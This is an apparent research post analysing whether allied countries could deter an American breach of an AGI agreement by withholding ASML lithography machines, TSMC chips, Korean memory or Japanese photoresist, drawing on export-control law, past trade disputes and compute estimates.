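If the Netherlands banned sales of lithography machines to the United States alone, it would hurt Intel and the American factories of TSMC, Samsung and Micron, but most of Nvidia's and Google's chips would keep coming, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. To stop those chips, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan too, even though Taiwan would have broken no agreement. To stop the memory chips as well, they would have to cut off South Korea, a fellow member of the coalition in Forethought's plan.

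Based on ASML's 2025 sales, cutting off the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would put at least €14 billion a year at risk, or 44% of the company's revenue, before counting any servicing. Machines brought in about €24.5 billion of its €32.7 billion in revenue that year, and nearly all the rest came from servicing and upgrades. The investment site Zacks gives the regional shares of machine sales as 33% for China, 25% for South Korea, 22% for Taiwan, 12% for the United States and 5% for Japan. Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers would also lose business, since ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

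*New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China's share of ASML's total revenue at 27% in 2025. ASML expected that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, as Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) reported. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, 33% of sales, but the market researcher TrendForce specifies that this is China's share of machine sales. The two 2025 figures are consistent, because a third of machine sales is about 25% of total revenue, and servicing and upgrades in China would account for the other two points or so.

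The United States accounted for about 16% of ASML's total revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, or some €5.2 billion. Machines made up only about €2.9 billion of that. Most of the remaining €2.3 billion or so, over 40% of American spending, must have gone on servicing and upgrades, compared with under 10% in China. These figures are approximate because the percentages are rounded, but American factories seem to rely heavily on ASML's continuing help.

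In principle, the Netherlands could target the United States more precisely by letting TSMC buy machines only if it stopped making AI chips for American customers. TSMC would then have to choose between its most important equipment supplier and its largest customers. But the Dutch government has little experience telling foreign companies what they may do with its country's technology, while the US government has a great deal.

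### How American law reaches Dutch machines

American export regulations cover goods in the United States and American-made goods anywhere in the world. They can also cover goods that a foreign company makes abroad, in two main ways.

One way Washington can block exports of Dutch lithography machines is through their American content. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product normally falls under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than 25% of its value. For example, a Dutch machine worth €50 million with €5 million of such parts would be below the threshold, at 10%, and ASML would need only a Dutch licence to export it. If Washington lowers the threshold to zero for that type of machine, a single controlled American part means that ASML also needs an American licence, which the US Commerce Department can refuse.

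The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can cover foreign goods made with specified American technology or software, or in plants whose main equipment derives from that technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts. Lithography machines contain chips, and nearly all chip designers use American software, so the US government can write a version of the rule that covers practically any of these machines. A company that ignores the rule risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers.

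Neither rule can make ASML sell machines, so they would not directly defeat a Dutch embargo, but they would let the United States retaliate by stopping ASML's sales to other countries. If the Dutch cut off Taiwan, Washington could forbid all sales to China, which would do the United States little harm and cost ASML billions of euros. That threat would be fairly credible, especially since many in Congress want such a ban anyway. Washington could also order Cymer to stop supplying light sources. That threat would be less credible, because it would stop ASML from building EUV machines for TSMC and so complete the embargo on American companies.

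The rules also weaken one of the punishments Forethought lists, which is to supply China instead. ASML could not build EUV machines for China without Cymer's light sources, and shipping the machines there would break American law.

### The talks of 2022 to 2024

The United States and the Netherlands spent two years negotiating over ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines to China, and Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who had taken part. The study sorts their answers into categories, such as whether the Netherlands would have restricted exports at the same time without American pressure, what gave the Dutch leverage, and why Washington held back the FDPR. This was the sequence of events:

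| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urges allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV exports with Prime Minister Rutte; the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| September 2023 | The Hague issues licences that allow shipments to China through January 2024 |
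| October 2023 | Washington applies a zero de minimis rule to somewhat less advanced models |
| January 2024 | The Hague revokes licences for two advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts matching controls on the less advanced models, and the American rule ceases to apply to them |
| December 2024 | Washington uses the FDPR to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

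The Dutch appear to have done quite well. Washington restricted its own companies first, which a US official publicly called a "down payment" to show allies that the US would share the burden. The Dutch controls took months to arrive, and ASML used the time to sell as much as it could. China's share of its DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. Even the zero de minimis rule helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced it to act.

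Dylan nevertheless concludes that the Dutch had little leverage. The Americans would not have restricted their own companies without expecting this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. When Washington learned of the surge in shipments, it complained and the Dutch revoked licences. A former US official said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

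The officials' reasons for not using the FDPR earlier are the most direct evidence on credibility. One described it as a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to apply. The Biden administration waited mainly because it was committed to its alliances. Some officials also worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would reduce American leverage later. None of the former US officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. Several interviewees found it hard to imagine the Netherlands using ASML against the United States, or winning if it tried.

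The Americans seem to have put q, the chance of punishment in the deterrence test, so low that they ignored it. But the Dutch had not threatened to withhold EUV machines, so the officials never had to decide whether to believe such a threat. The case suggests that merely having a chokepoint does not give a government leverage.

The study draws three conditions for leverage from the case. The weaker country must control something that the stronger one cannot easily replace. Losing it must hurt the stronger country more than withholding it hurts the weaker one. And the weaker country must be able to withstand escalation, in the same industry or in areas such as finance and security, for as long as the dispute lasts. ASML clearly meets the first condition. According to the study, it is doubtful that the other two are met, and stopping EUV deliveries would be "mutually assured destruction at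 best".

The second condition is the comparison of losses that Slantchev rejects, and it is stricter than necessary. Credibility depends on how much punishment would achieve. The Dutch had little to gain from punishing the United States in 2022, when they were defending some of ASML's sales to China. An embargo on the United States and Taiwan would have cost them far more than those sales were worth. After a breach of an AGI agreement, they might be trying to avoid permanent subordination to a foreign power, so B in the credibility test could be many times larger.

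The third condition is harder to dismiss, because Washington could escalate regardless of what the dispute was about. The alliance might also protect the Netherlands less than it did in 2022, when American officials held back because they valued Dutch goodwill. A US government that had just seized a joint AGI project would already have shown that it was willing to lose that goodwill.

This is one case, and the post does not state how many officials took part. They all spoke after the event, and the Americans may have been more comfortable recalling loyalty to allies than fear of them. Still, the absence of any mention of retaliation is striking, because it would have been an easy excuse for officials who wanted to explain why they had moved slowly.

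### The case for European leverage

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel are more optimistic about the leverage that ASML gives Europe. They argue that the EU should seek "sovereignty through indispensability" by controlling inputs that others cannot do without, instead of trying to make every kind of chip itself. They expect this to make other powers need Europe's cooperation for their own plans, let Europe threaten retaliation if those powers used their chokepoints against it, and give them a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and well supplied.

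Poitiers and Schenk say that American control over lithography exports to China works only if the Dutch cooperate. The zero de minimis rule of 2023 suggests that this is only partly true, because Washington extended its own law to Dutch machines without waiting for The Hague. Still, it preferred Dutch controls and withdrew its rule once it got them. Poitiers and Schenk also call the retaliation threat "credible", but they do not compare the harm it would do to each side. Commercial interest may be more dependable than either the need for cooperation or the threat of retaliation. TSMC, Nvidia and the American cloud companies all need ASML to prosper, and they would lobby against a breach that endangered their supplies, whether or not the Dutch threatened anything.

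Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, objects that the dependence is unequal. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, its machines' light source comes from California, and American law covers nearly everything the company builds. Casteels adds that the Dutch government has restricted ASML only under American pressure. Export licensing is a national power, so the United States can press the Netherlands separately from the rest of the EU.

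Some people go further than Poitiers and Schenk and argue that the EU could halt AI progress by banning exports of EUV machines and Zeiss's optics. This is quite plausible over several years, because no other company could replace either product. But progress wouldn't halt in the first year, because the installed machines would keep making chips and developers would keep improving their software. The embargo would also stop progress for everyone who buys chips from TSMC, including the Europeans.

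The Dutch government also does not run ASML. In 2023 the number of machines going to China surprised ministers, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in person. According to one US official, Wennink had blamed the Dutch government when the Americans complained. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj writes that ASML keeps its technical lead by exchanging data with a handful of leading customers. An embargo would cut ASML off from some of them, which would give the company strong reasons to resist and might erode the lead that makes an embargo effective.

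### The MATCH Act

A dispute in late 2026 came closer to a real test, because the United States was threatening the Netherlands with a large loss. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The original bill would have banned exports of DUV immersion machines to all of China and given allies 150 days to adopt the same controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

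The version before the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows more time but is just as demanding. Officials would have 90 days to list the equipment that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips or chipmaking tools. They would also start talks with the allies that produce such equipment. After 240 days, or 300 with a one-off waiver, they would have to certify that every such ally had adopted equivalent controls. If any had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to that ally's equipment.

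The bill defines this jurisdiction very broadly, including foreign products with any controlled American content, products of American technology or software, and products containing chips presumably designed or made with American tools. ASML would need a licence to service machines at the listed Chinese factories, and servicing includes remote repairs, software updates, training and advice. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from most of the controls. If an ally adopted matching rules, Washington could lift its own, but it would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

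For most of the year the bill looked unlikely to pass. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, attributes its revival to a scandal in November over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, which strengthened the supporters of tougher controls. Those supporters planned to attach it to the defence bill that Congress aims to pass every year. Reiners expects that the White House would have some discretion over how strictly to apply the new controls.

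The Dutch government objected strongly. Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026) described The Hague as preparing for a confrontation. In the lobbying that followed, members of parliament wrote to Congress, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to it, and Sjoerdsma arranged a hurried trip to Washington. None of these steps involved a threat to withhold machines, parts or servicing from American customers.

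The EU supported the Dutch position in similar terms. On 30 November its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's own export controls as "effective" and insisted that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). He also wanted controls between allies to be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). That principle leaves open what the EU would do if Washington imposed the controls anyway.

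Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. Five days earlier, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due to hold talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

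The Dutch restraint makes sense given the sums involved. The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If the Netherlands had retaliated by cutting off American customers, it would have risked about another €5 billion a year without stopping the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Cutting off Taiwan too would have risked still more and harmed a bystander. Lobbying cost almost nothing and may have helped delay the bill. The dispute therefore does not show that the Dutch would be equally restrained after an American seizure of AGI, when far more would be at stake. But Washington has now seen the Netherlands face a direct threat to its most valuable company without using its strongest weapon.

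The MATCH Act would also affect what the Netherlands could do later. ASML can partly make up for lost sales elsewhere by selling more DUV machines to China, which gives it something to fall back on if it loses American cooperation. If Congress closed the Chinese market, ASML would depend even more on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo on those countries would cost it a larger share of its remaining business. But a law that covers any machine with a single American part also gives ASML a reason to remove American parts wherever it can. That would take many years for EUV because the light source is American.

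### Substitutes for ASML's machines

The Dutch hold over American chip supply will last only as long as nobody else makes machines that can print advanced chips in large numbers. Japan's Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into a coating on the wafer. The stamps carry extremely fine features and wear out with use, and analysts whom Dylan cites do not expect the method to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips. Other approaches write the pattern with many electron beams at once, or use materials whose molecules arrange themselves into regular lines, but neither yet threatens ASML's position. China is investing heavily in its own EUV machines, but its lithography industry meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS.

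The US government is supporting an American alternative to the machine's light source. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a Californian start-up. xLight is developing a particle accelerator that sends fast electrons through a row of magnets, which makes them emit EUV light. One accelerator could supply several lithography machines. xLight intends to connect its source to ASML's machines, so it would replace Trumpf's laser and Cymer's tin droplets but not ASML's machine or Zeiss's mirrors. If xLight succeeded, Germany would lose one of its two chokepoints, the Netherlands would keep its own, and the United States would have a stronger hold on the light source.

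Substrate, another American start-up, announced in 2025 that it was developing a complete lithography machine that prints with X-rays. To free the United States from ASML, it would have to match EUV machines in the fineness of their patterns, speed and reliability over millions of wafers. ASML and its partners took about two decades to bring EUV from early research to mass production.

A substitute could weaken the Dutch threat well before it was as good as EUV. An American government willing to pay several times the normal price for AI chips could use a slower machine or repeated DUV exposures, as Chinese chipmakers have done. The partners would have some warning, because a new kind of lithography needs factories, suppliers and years of trial production, which are hard to hide from ASML while it services machines nearby.

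## Withholding chips, memory and materials

A lithography machine keeps working for years after ASML delivers it, but chip factories use up chemicals and blank wafers every day, and AI companies must keep buying chips to grow. Suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could therefore do damage sooner than ASML could. The closer their product is to a working data centre, the sooner the damage would come. A halt to finished chips would slow new installations within weeks. A halt to photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, would have no effect until factories had used up their stocks, and the last coated wafers would still need about three months of processing before packaging.

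### Processors and packaging from Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS packaging, according to CNAS. Its 3-nanometre production lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's newest AI chips, have run close to or above full capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have booked all of its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. A new factory takes two to four years to build. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but adapting a chip design to their processes usually takes more than a year.

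Taiwan's government could stop exports quickly. The Foreign Trade Act requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, and the government can extend the requirement to more products and destinations. In September 2025, during a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office in South Africa, the government announced that exporters would need permission to send chips and dozens of other products there. It suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa proposed talks. But South Africa is a small customer, while the United States is TSMC's largest market and Taiwan's main protector against China.

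TSMC earned about $120 billion in 2025, roughly three-quarters of it from North American customers. Losing them all would cost it about $90 billion a year, equivalent to about a tenth of Taiwan's GDP. Withholding only AI chips would cost less. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers spent about $53 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, and part of that went to memory makers. Five American technology companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and a lot of that would be wasted without a much smaller amount of Taiwanese output.

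A ban on direct exports to the United States would also miss many chips, because companies assemble AI servers in Mexico and elsewhere. Taiwan and Mexico together account for about half of US trade in AI-related products, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026). Taiwan would need to control who ultimately uses each chip, and American cloud companies could still install chips in their data centres abroad. Taiwan could avoid this problem by stopping all chip exports, but that would punish every other country too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

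### Memory from South Korea

SK Hynix made more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and Samsung and Micron each made around a fifth. Each AI processor design needs a fixed amount of HBM, so if South Korea, home to SK Hynix and Samsung, stopped exports, production of AI chips could fall by nearly 80%. Buyers' stocks would not cover the shortfall for long, because memory has been scarce since 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

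American-owned Micron could expand its share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by shifting production from standard memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard memory, according to CNAS, so phone and computer makers, already short of memory, would lose several gigabytes for each one that went to AI. Micron also makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. If Japan joined the embargo, it could stop exports from Micron's factory in Hiroshima.

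South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the trade ministry require licences for strategic goods. It also allows special restrictions on a country that denies South Korea its rights under a treaty, a provision well suited to a breach of an AGI agreement. SK Hynix would resist, since customers in the United States accounted for roughly two-thirds of its 2025 sales of about 97 trillion won ($68 billion).

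The shortage would soften that loss. A memory maker that stopped producing HBM for American customers could use the wafers to make three or four gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gave up, and sell them to phone makers that were short of memory. CNAS reports that some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. In the credibility test, C would be lower during a shortage, when L would also be highest. This advantage would disappear in a slump, when SK Hynix would need every customer it had. TSMC has less freedom to redirect its production because most companies that design advanced chips are American.

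### Materials and tools from Japan

Japan exported only $31 billion of chips in 2023, compared with Taiwan's $166 billion and South Korea's $86 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Its leverage comes from products that other countries need to make chips. The shares below are approximate.

| Product | Use | Japanese companies' share |
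|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Coating in which light forms the pattern | About 90%, and nearly all for EUV |
| Silicon wafers | Discs on which factories build chips | About half |
| EUV mask blanks | Plates that carry the chip pattern | Nearly all |
| Coating and developing machines | Apply and process the photoresist | About 90% |
| Build-up film | Insulates the wiring beneath a packaged chip | Over 95% |

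Withholding photoresist would probably take effect fastest. Photoresist keeps for only a few months and needs cold storage, so a factory can't stockpile several years' supply. A factory also can't quickly switch brands, because small chemical differences ruin wafers. In early 2019, a bad batch forced TSMC to scrap wafers, which cut its quarterly revenue by about $550 million. Testing and adjusting a new photoresist normally takes six months to two years. The American company Lam Research sells equipment that deposits a dry photoresist, which could eventually give the United States its own supply for EUV lithography.

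The wafers, plates and film would also run out within months. A ban on coating machines would work more like a ban on lithography machines, because machines already installed would keep running and only new factories would be affected.

Japan has strong legal powers over these goods under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. It already requires licences for the most advanced photoresists, so it could restrict supply just by granting fewer licences. A state-backed fund also bought JSR, a leading photoresist maker, in 2024. The income at stake is small, since world sales of photoresist for chips are only a few billion dollars a year. In this respect photoresist is almost ideal to withhold, with a low C and a high L.

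As with ASML's machines, the difficulty is that most of the factories supplying American AI companies are outside the United States. Japan could stop supplying Intel, Micron's American factories and TSMC's Arizona plant, but to stop most of the chips for those companies it would also have to cut off Taiwan and South Korea, or persuade them to take part.

### What a cutoff would do to American compute

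A cutoff stops new chips from arriving but leaves the installed ones running. The sales estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* help gauge how much damage a cutoff would do.

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The five largest shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of that year, according to the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year (26% a quarter), as Epoch AI finds they have since 2024, sales for 2026 would total about 33 million, bringing the world stock to 53 million by the end of the year.

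Two recent findings in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* fit this estimate. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, and applying the same growth rate to Google's late-2025 figure gives 1.9 million. World computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year, which matches the estimated rise from 16 million in September 2025 to 42 million a year later. A count of large data centres described in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher stock, about 44 million by July, but it includes sites still under construction.

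*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. If that share also applies to sales since mid-2026, and the 72% average since 2022 applies to the earlier stock, the United States has about 39 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

Suppose a cutoff began on 1 January 2027. If supply had continued to grow at the recent rate, the world would have bought another 83 million H100-equivalents that year and the United States would have received 78% of them:

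39 + 0.78 × 83 ≈ 104

The table compares this with other cases. In the case where only Korean memory stops, Micron's memory supports a fifth of normal world chip production, and the United States gets all of those chips.

| Supply during 2027 | American stock at the end of 2027 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 104 |
| Sales stay at the level of late 2026 | 75 |
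| All supply stops after six months | 64 |
| Korean memory stops at once | 56 |
| All supply stops at once | 39 |

A complete and immediate cutoff would therefore leave the United States with a bit over a third of the compute it expected, but as much as it had before. The amount in use would rise at first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of about three months between selling a chip and switching it on, so nearly 9 million of the 39 million would not yet be installed. Some chips would fail during the year, but most last for several years.

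The growth rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in large numbers. If growth slowed, the United States would lose less from a cutoff.

### A defector that is nearly finished

The same figures give an estimate of how long a cutoff would delay a project that needs a fixed amount of computing. If supply kept growing, the American stock would average about 67 million H100-equivalents during 2027, or 67 million chip-years of computing over the year. If the stock stayed at 39 million, the same work would take about 1.7 years. This assumes that the project uses a constant share of American compute and that software doesn't improve.

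| Time to finish with growing supply | Time to finish after an immediate cutoff |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 20 months |
| 24 months | 6 years |

A cutoff would severely punish a government that expected to need two more years, but would delay one that was three months from success by less than two weeks. If the partners withheld photoresist and this took six months to affect deliveries, neither of the shorter projects would be delayed.

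Washington could also give the project a larger share of the chips, since the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the government doubled the project's share as soon as the cutoff began, work that would have taken 12 months with growing supply would take about 10. Other customers would have fewer chips, and the reassigned chips might be in the wrong places or too poorly connected for a single large training run. Still, this option seriously weakens the punishment, because a cutoff would have to last for years to do more harm than Washington could undo by commandeering data centres.

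Even a small part of the American chip stock could exceed Forethought's proposed limit of 10^27 operations. One million H100s, about 2.5% of the American total, would reach it in 29 days if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak. Old chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

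If the defector already has enough chips to train AGI, its partners can punish it only by making everything else it wants to do with AI slower and more expensive. Running a powerful system across a whole economy may take far more chips than training it. A government that had AGI but too few chips to use it widely might be willing to bargain, unless the system quickly helped it replace its suppliers.

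### Production moves to the United States

Washington has been trying to reduce its dependence on Asian factories, with tariffs as one of its main tools. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced an agreement under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Companies building factories in the United States could import chips free of the planned semiconductor tariffs, up to a quota based on the size of the planned factory. But Waugh finds that tariff exemptions have shielded much of the trade in AI-related products, which made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Those exemptions are good evidence that the government knows how much a shortage would hurt.

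TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. It was designed for about 20,000 wafers a month, under 2% of TSMC's total capacity, but it could still be quite important for AI. A wafer might yield 40 good dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip uses two dies and is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a factory that made nothing else could produce the processors for some 11 million H100-equivalents a year. If the cutoff were immediate, this would raise the American stock from 39 million to about 50 million.

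TSMC makes wafers for AI processors in Arizona, but the United States could not finish the processors alone. TSMC has sent those wafers to Taiwan for packaging, and the packaging company Amkor does not expect its large Arizona plant to start production until 2028. Intel has run an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico since 2024, but Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's methods. U.S. memory production is further behind. Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and SK Hynix planned to start packaging high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in 2028. During 2027, South Korea's hold over memory would therefore be stronger than Taiwan's hold over processors.

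In late 2025 Intel began making chips, mostly its own computer processors, in Arizona with 18A, its most advanced process. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in the company, which gives Washington an interest in directing AI work there. An outside designer would still need time to redesign its chips for 18A, and Intel would need Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines.

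TSMC is investing $165 billion in six Arizona factories, which it expects eventually to hold about 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity. Customers had fully booked the fourth factory before construction began, according to CNAS. If TSMC kept 90% of the advanced market and Taiwan could withhold only the 70% of TSMC's output made on the island, the share of the market at risk would fall from 90% to 63%. By the constant-elasticity formula with s at 3, a complete Taiwanese cutoff would then raise the price to 1.6 times its normal level instead of 3.2 times.

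The factories would also be on American soil. In a crisis Washington could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, and it might take over a plant whose owner tried to close it. Running the plant without Taiwanese help would be harder than seizing it, especially after equipment broke. Taiwanese officials have said they want to keep the newest technology at home and overseas factories two generations behind. This would preserve some leverage, but a defector could make up for older technology by using more chips and electricity.

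### Japan's controls of 2019

Japan has already restricted exports of chip materials to an American ally. In October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had forced to work during the colonial period. The Japanese government held that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 it announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning chips, and fluorinated polyimide for displays. It called this a security measure and denied that it was retaliation, but most observers in both countries linked it to the court's decision.

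South Korea bought over 90% of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and a little over 40% of its hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix looked for other suppliers and used their stockpiles. Japan approved its first photoresist shipment in early August, and chip production continued without serious interruption. Japan seems to have wanted to frighten South Korea without closing factories that Japanese electronics firms also relied on.

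Seoul retaliated by complaining to the World Trade Organization, removing Japan from its list of trusted export destinations and announcing that it would leave an agreement to share military intelligence. Under American pressure, it suspended that withdrawal hours before it was due to take effect. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothes and holidays. The government also paid Korean firms to develop substitutes. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020, so the Japanese producers lost customers they had served for decades.

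The Korean government did not yield on the court ruling. In March 2023, under a new president who wanted better relations, it proposed that a Korean foundation pay the victims, and Japan then lifted the controls. The change of government probably mattered more than the controls, which had done little damage for years.

### China's controls of 2025

China's rare earth controls worked much better. China does more than 60% of the world's rare earth mining and 90% of its processing, according to *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, Beijing required export licences for seven rare earth elements, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers use in powerful magnets. By May, China was exporting about three-quarters fewer rare earth magnets than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago car factory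 for a week.

Both countries meanwhile raised tariffs until American duties on Chinese goods reached 145%. In May they agreed in Geneva to cut these tariffs sharply for 90 days, but American manufacturers still had trouble getting rare earths. Washington eased its restrictions on chip design software during talks over the summer, and in August it allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some AI chips to China.

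The second round began on 29 September, when the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded ten days later with much broader controls. Some of them, China's version of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), covered foreign products that contained even a small amount of Chinese rare earths. The two presidents met on 30 October, and their governments then suspended both sets of measures for a year. The US also dropped planned sanctions over Chinese hacking and allowed the sale of a more advanced Nvidia chip to China.

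| | Japan, 2019 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Licences for three materials | Licences for seven rare earths, then threatened much wider controls |
| Damage | Delays, with little effect on chip output | Shortages and some factory closures |
| Response | Complaints, boycotts and substitutes | Higher tariffs and new technology controls, then talks |
| Result | No concession until a new government took office in Seoul | Tariff cuts, access to AI chips and suspension of the ownership rule |

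Natalucci and Rebucci treat these events as evidence of "mutually assured destruction" in economic form. They argue that the weaker side needs only a credible ability to inflict enough economic damage, not equal power. The sequence of events supports this, but reading it as a simple list of American concessions overstates China's gains. Washington had imposed the software restrictions in May, after the rare earth controls, so lifting them only reversed its own retaliation. Nvidia was lobbying to sell chips in China anyway, and falling financial markets gave Trump another reason to limit the tariff war.

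The threat of punishment also failed to deter the United States at first. American officials had seen the April controls disrupt factories, yet they issued the ownership rule in September. They suspended it only after China announced more punishment. In Schelling's terms, Beijing was more successful at compellence than at deterrence, although compellence is usually harder.

### Why China did better, and whether an ally could copy it

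China's controls caused shortages, whereas Japan kept approving most shipments. American buyers also had fewer alternatives than Samsung. Natalucci and Rebucci report estimates that the United States and its allies are at least five years from meaningful independence in rare earth processing. The licences let Beijing adjust supply week by week, withholding enough to hurt buyers while releasing enough to reward progress in the talks.

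The demands also differed. Japan wanted a democratic government to circumvent its own highest court on a matter of national memory. China wanted the United States to withdraw recent tariffs and regulations, which the president could do with a signature and present as part of a deal, and it offered to resume the shipments in return. The weaker members of an AGI coalition would be closer to Japan's position if they demanded that the United States give up a finished system, and closer to China's if they wanted it to admit inspectors or pause a project that had barely begun.

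Withholding rare earths cost China little because they bring in little money, and the threat of American retaliation had already lost some of its force because the United States had raised its tariffs so high. Beijing could bear the retaliation that was still possible. It does not depend on American troops, and it directs its exporters much more firmly than Tokyo or Seoul can. An ally would start with more to lose, so its threat would be less believable even if it had the same market share.

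Japan could copy some parts of the method. It could slow its photoresist licences without announcing an embargo, at little direct cost, and offer to speed them up once inspectors were back in an American data centre. This would work only if Taiwan and South Korea tolerated the disruption to their factories and their stocks were low enough for Washington to notice within weeks. The approach would be best suited to an early, limited breach. Rare earth restrictions hurt American carmakers and weapons manufacturers without directly stopping the leading AI firms. Restricting photoresist would affect the AI firms' own supplies, so Japan would be withholding something closely tied to its demand about AI.

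Withholding supplies would also encourage the United States to replace them, as Korean companies did with Japanese hydrogen fluoride. After China's first controls in 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Losing a chokepoint is a serious loss for a country that expects decades of trade disputes. It would matter less to partners facing a secret AGI project, since they might need the cutoff to work only once.

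## What the United States can withhold in return

If South Korea stopped exporting memory or Japan stopped exporting photoresist, the United States could retaliate. In the credibility test, R is the harm this retaliation would do to the partners. American companies supply most allied countries with their best AI models, much of their cloud computing and most of their AI chips. The US government also controls access to the dollar and helps to defend nearly all of these countries. Washington could withhold some of these things with little harm to Americans, but withholding others would hurt Americans badly. The table gives rough estimates for a cutoff aimed at one ally or a small group.

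| What Washington withholds | Time to take effect | Cost to the United States | Closest use against an ally or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI models | Minutes to hours | Low, but rising with foreign sales | Worldwide directive, June 2026 |
| Cloud services | Hours to days | High | Sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2025 |
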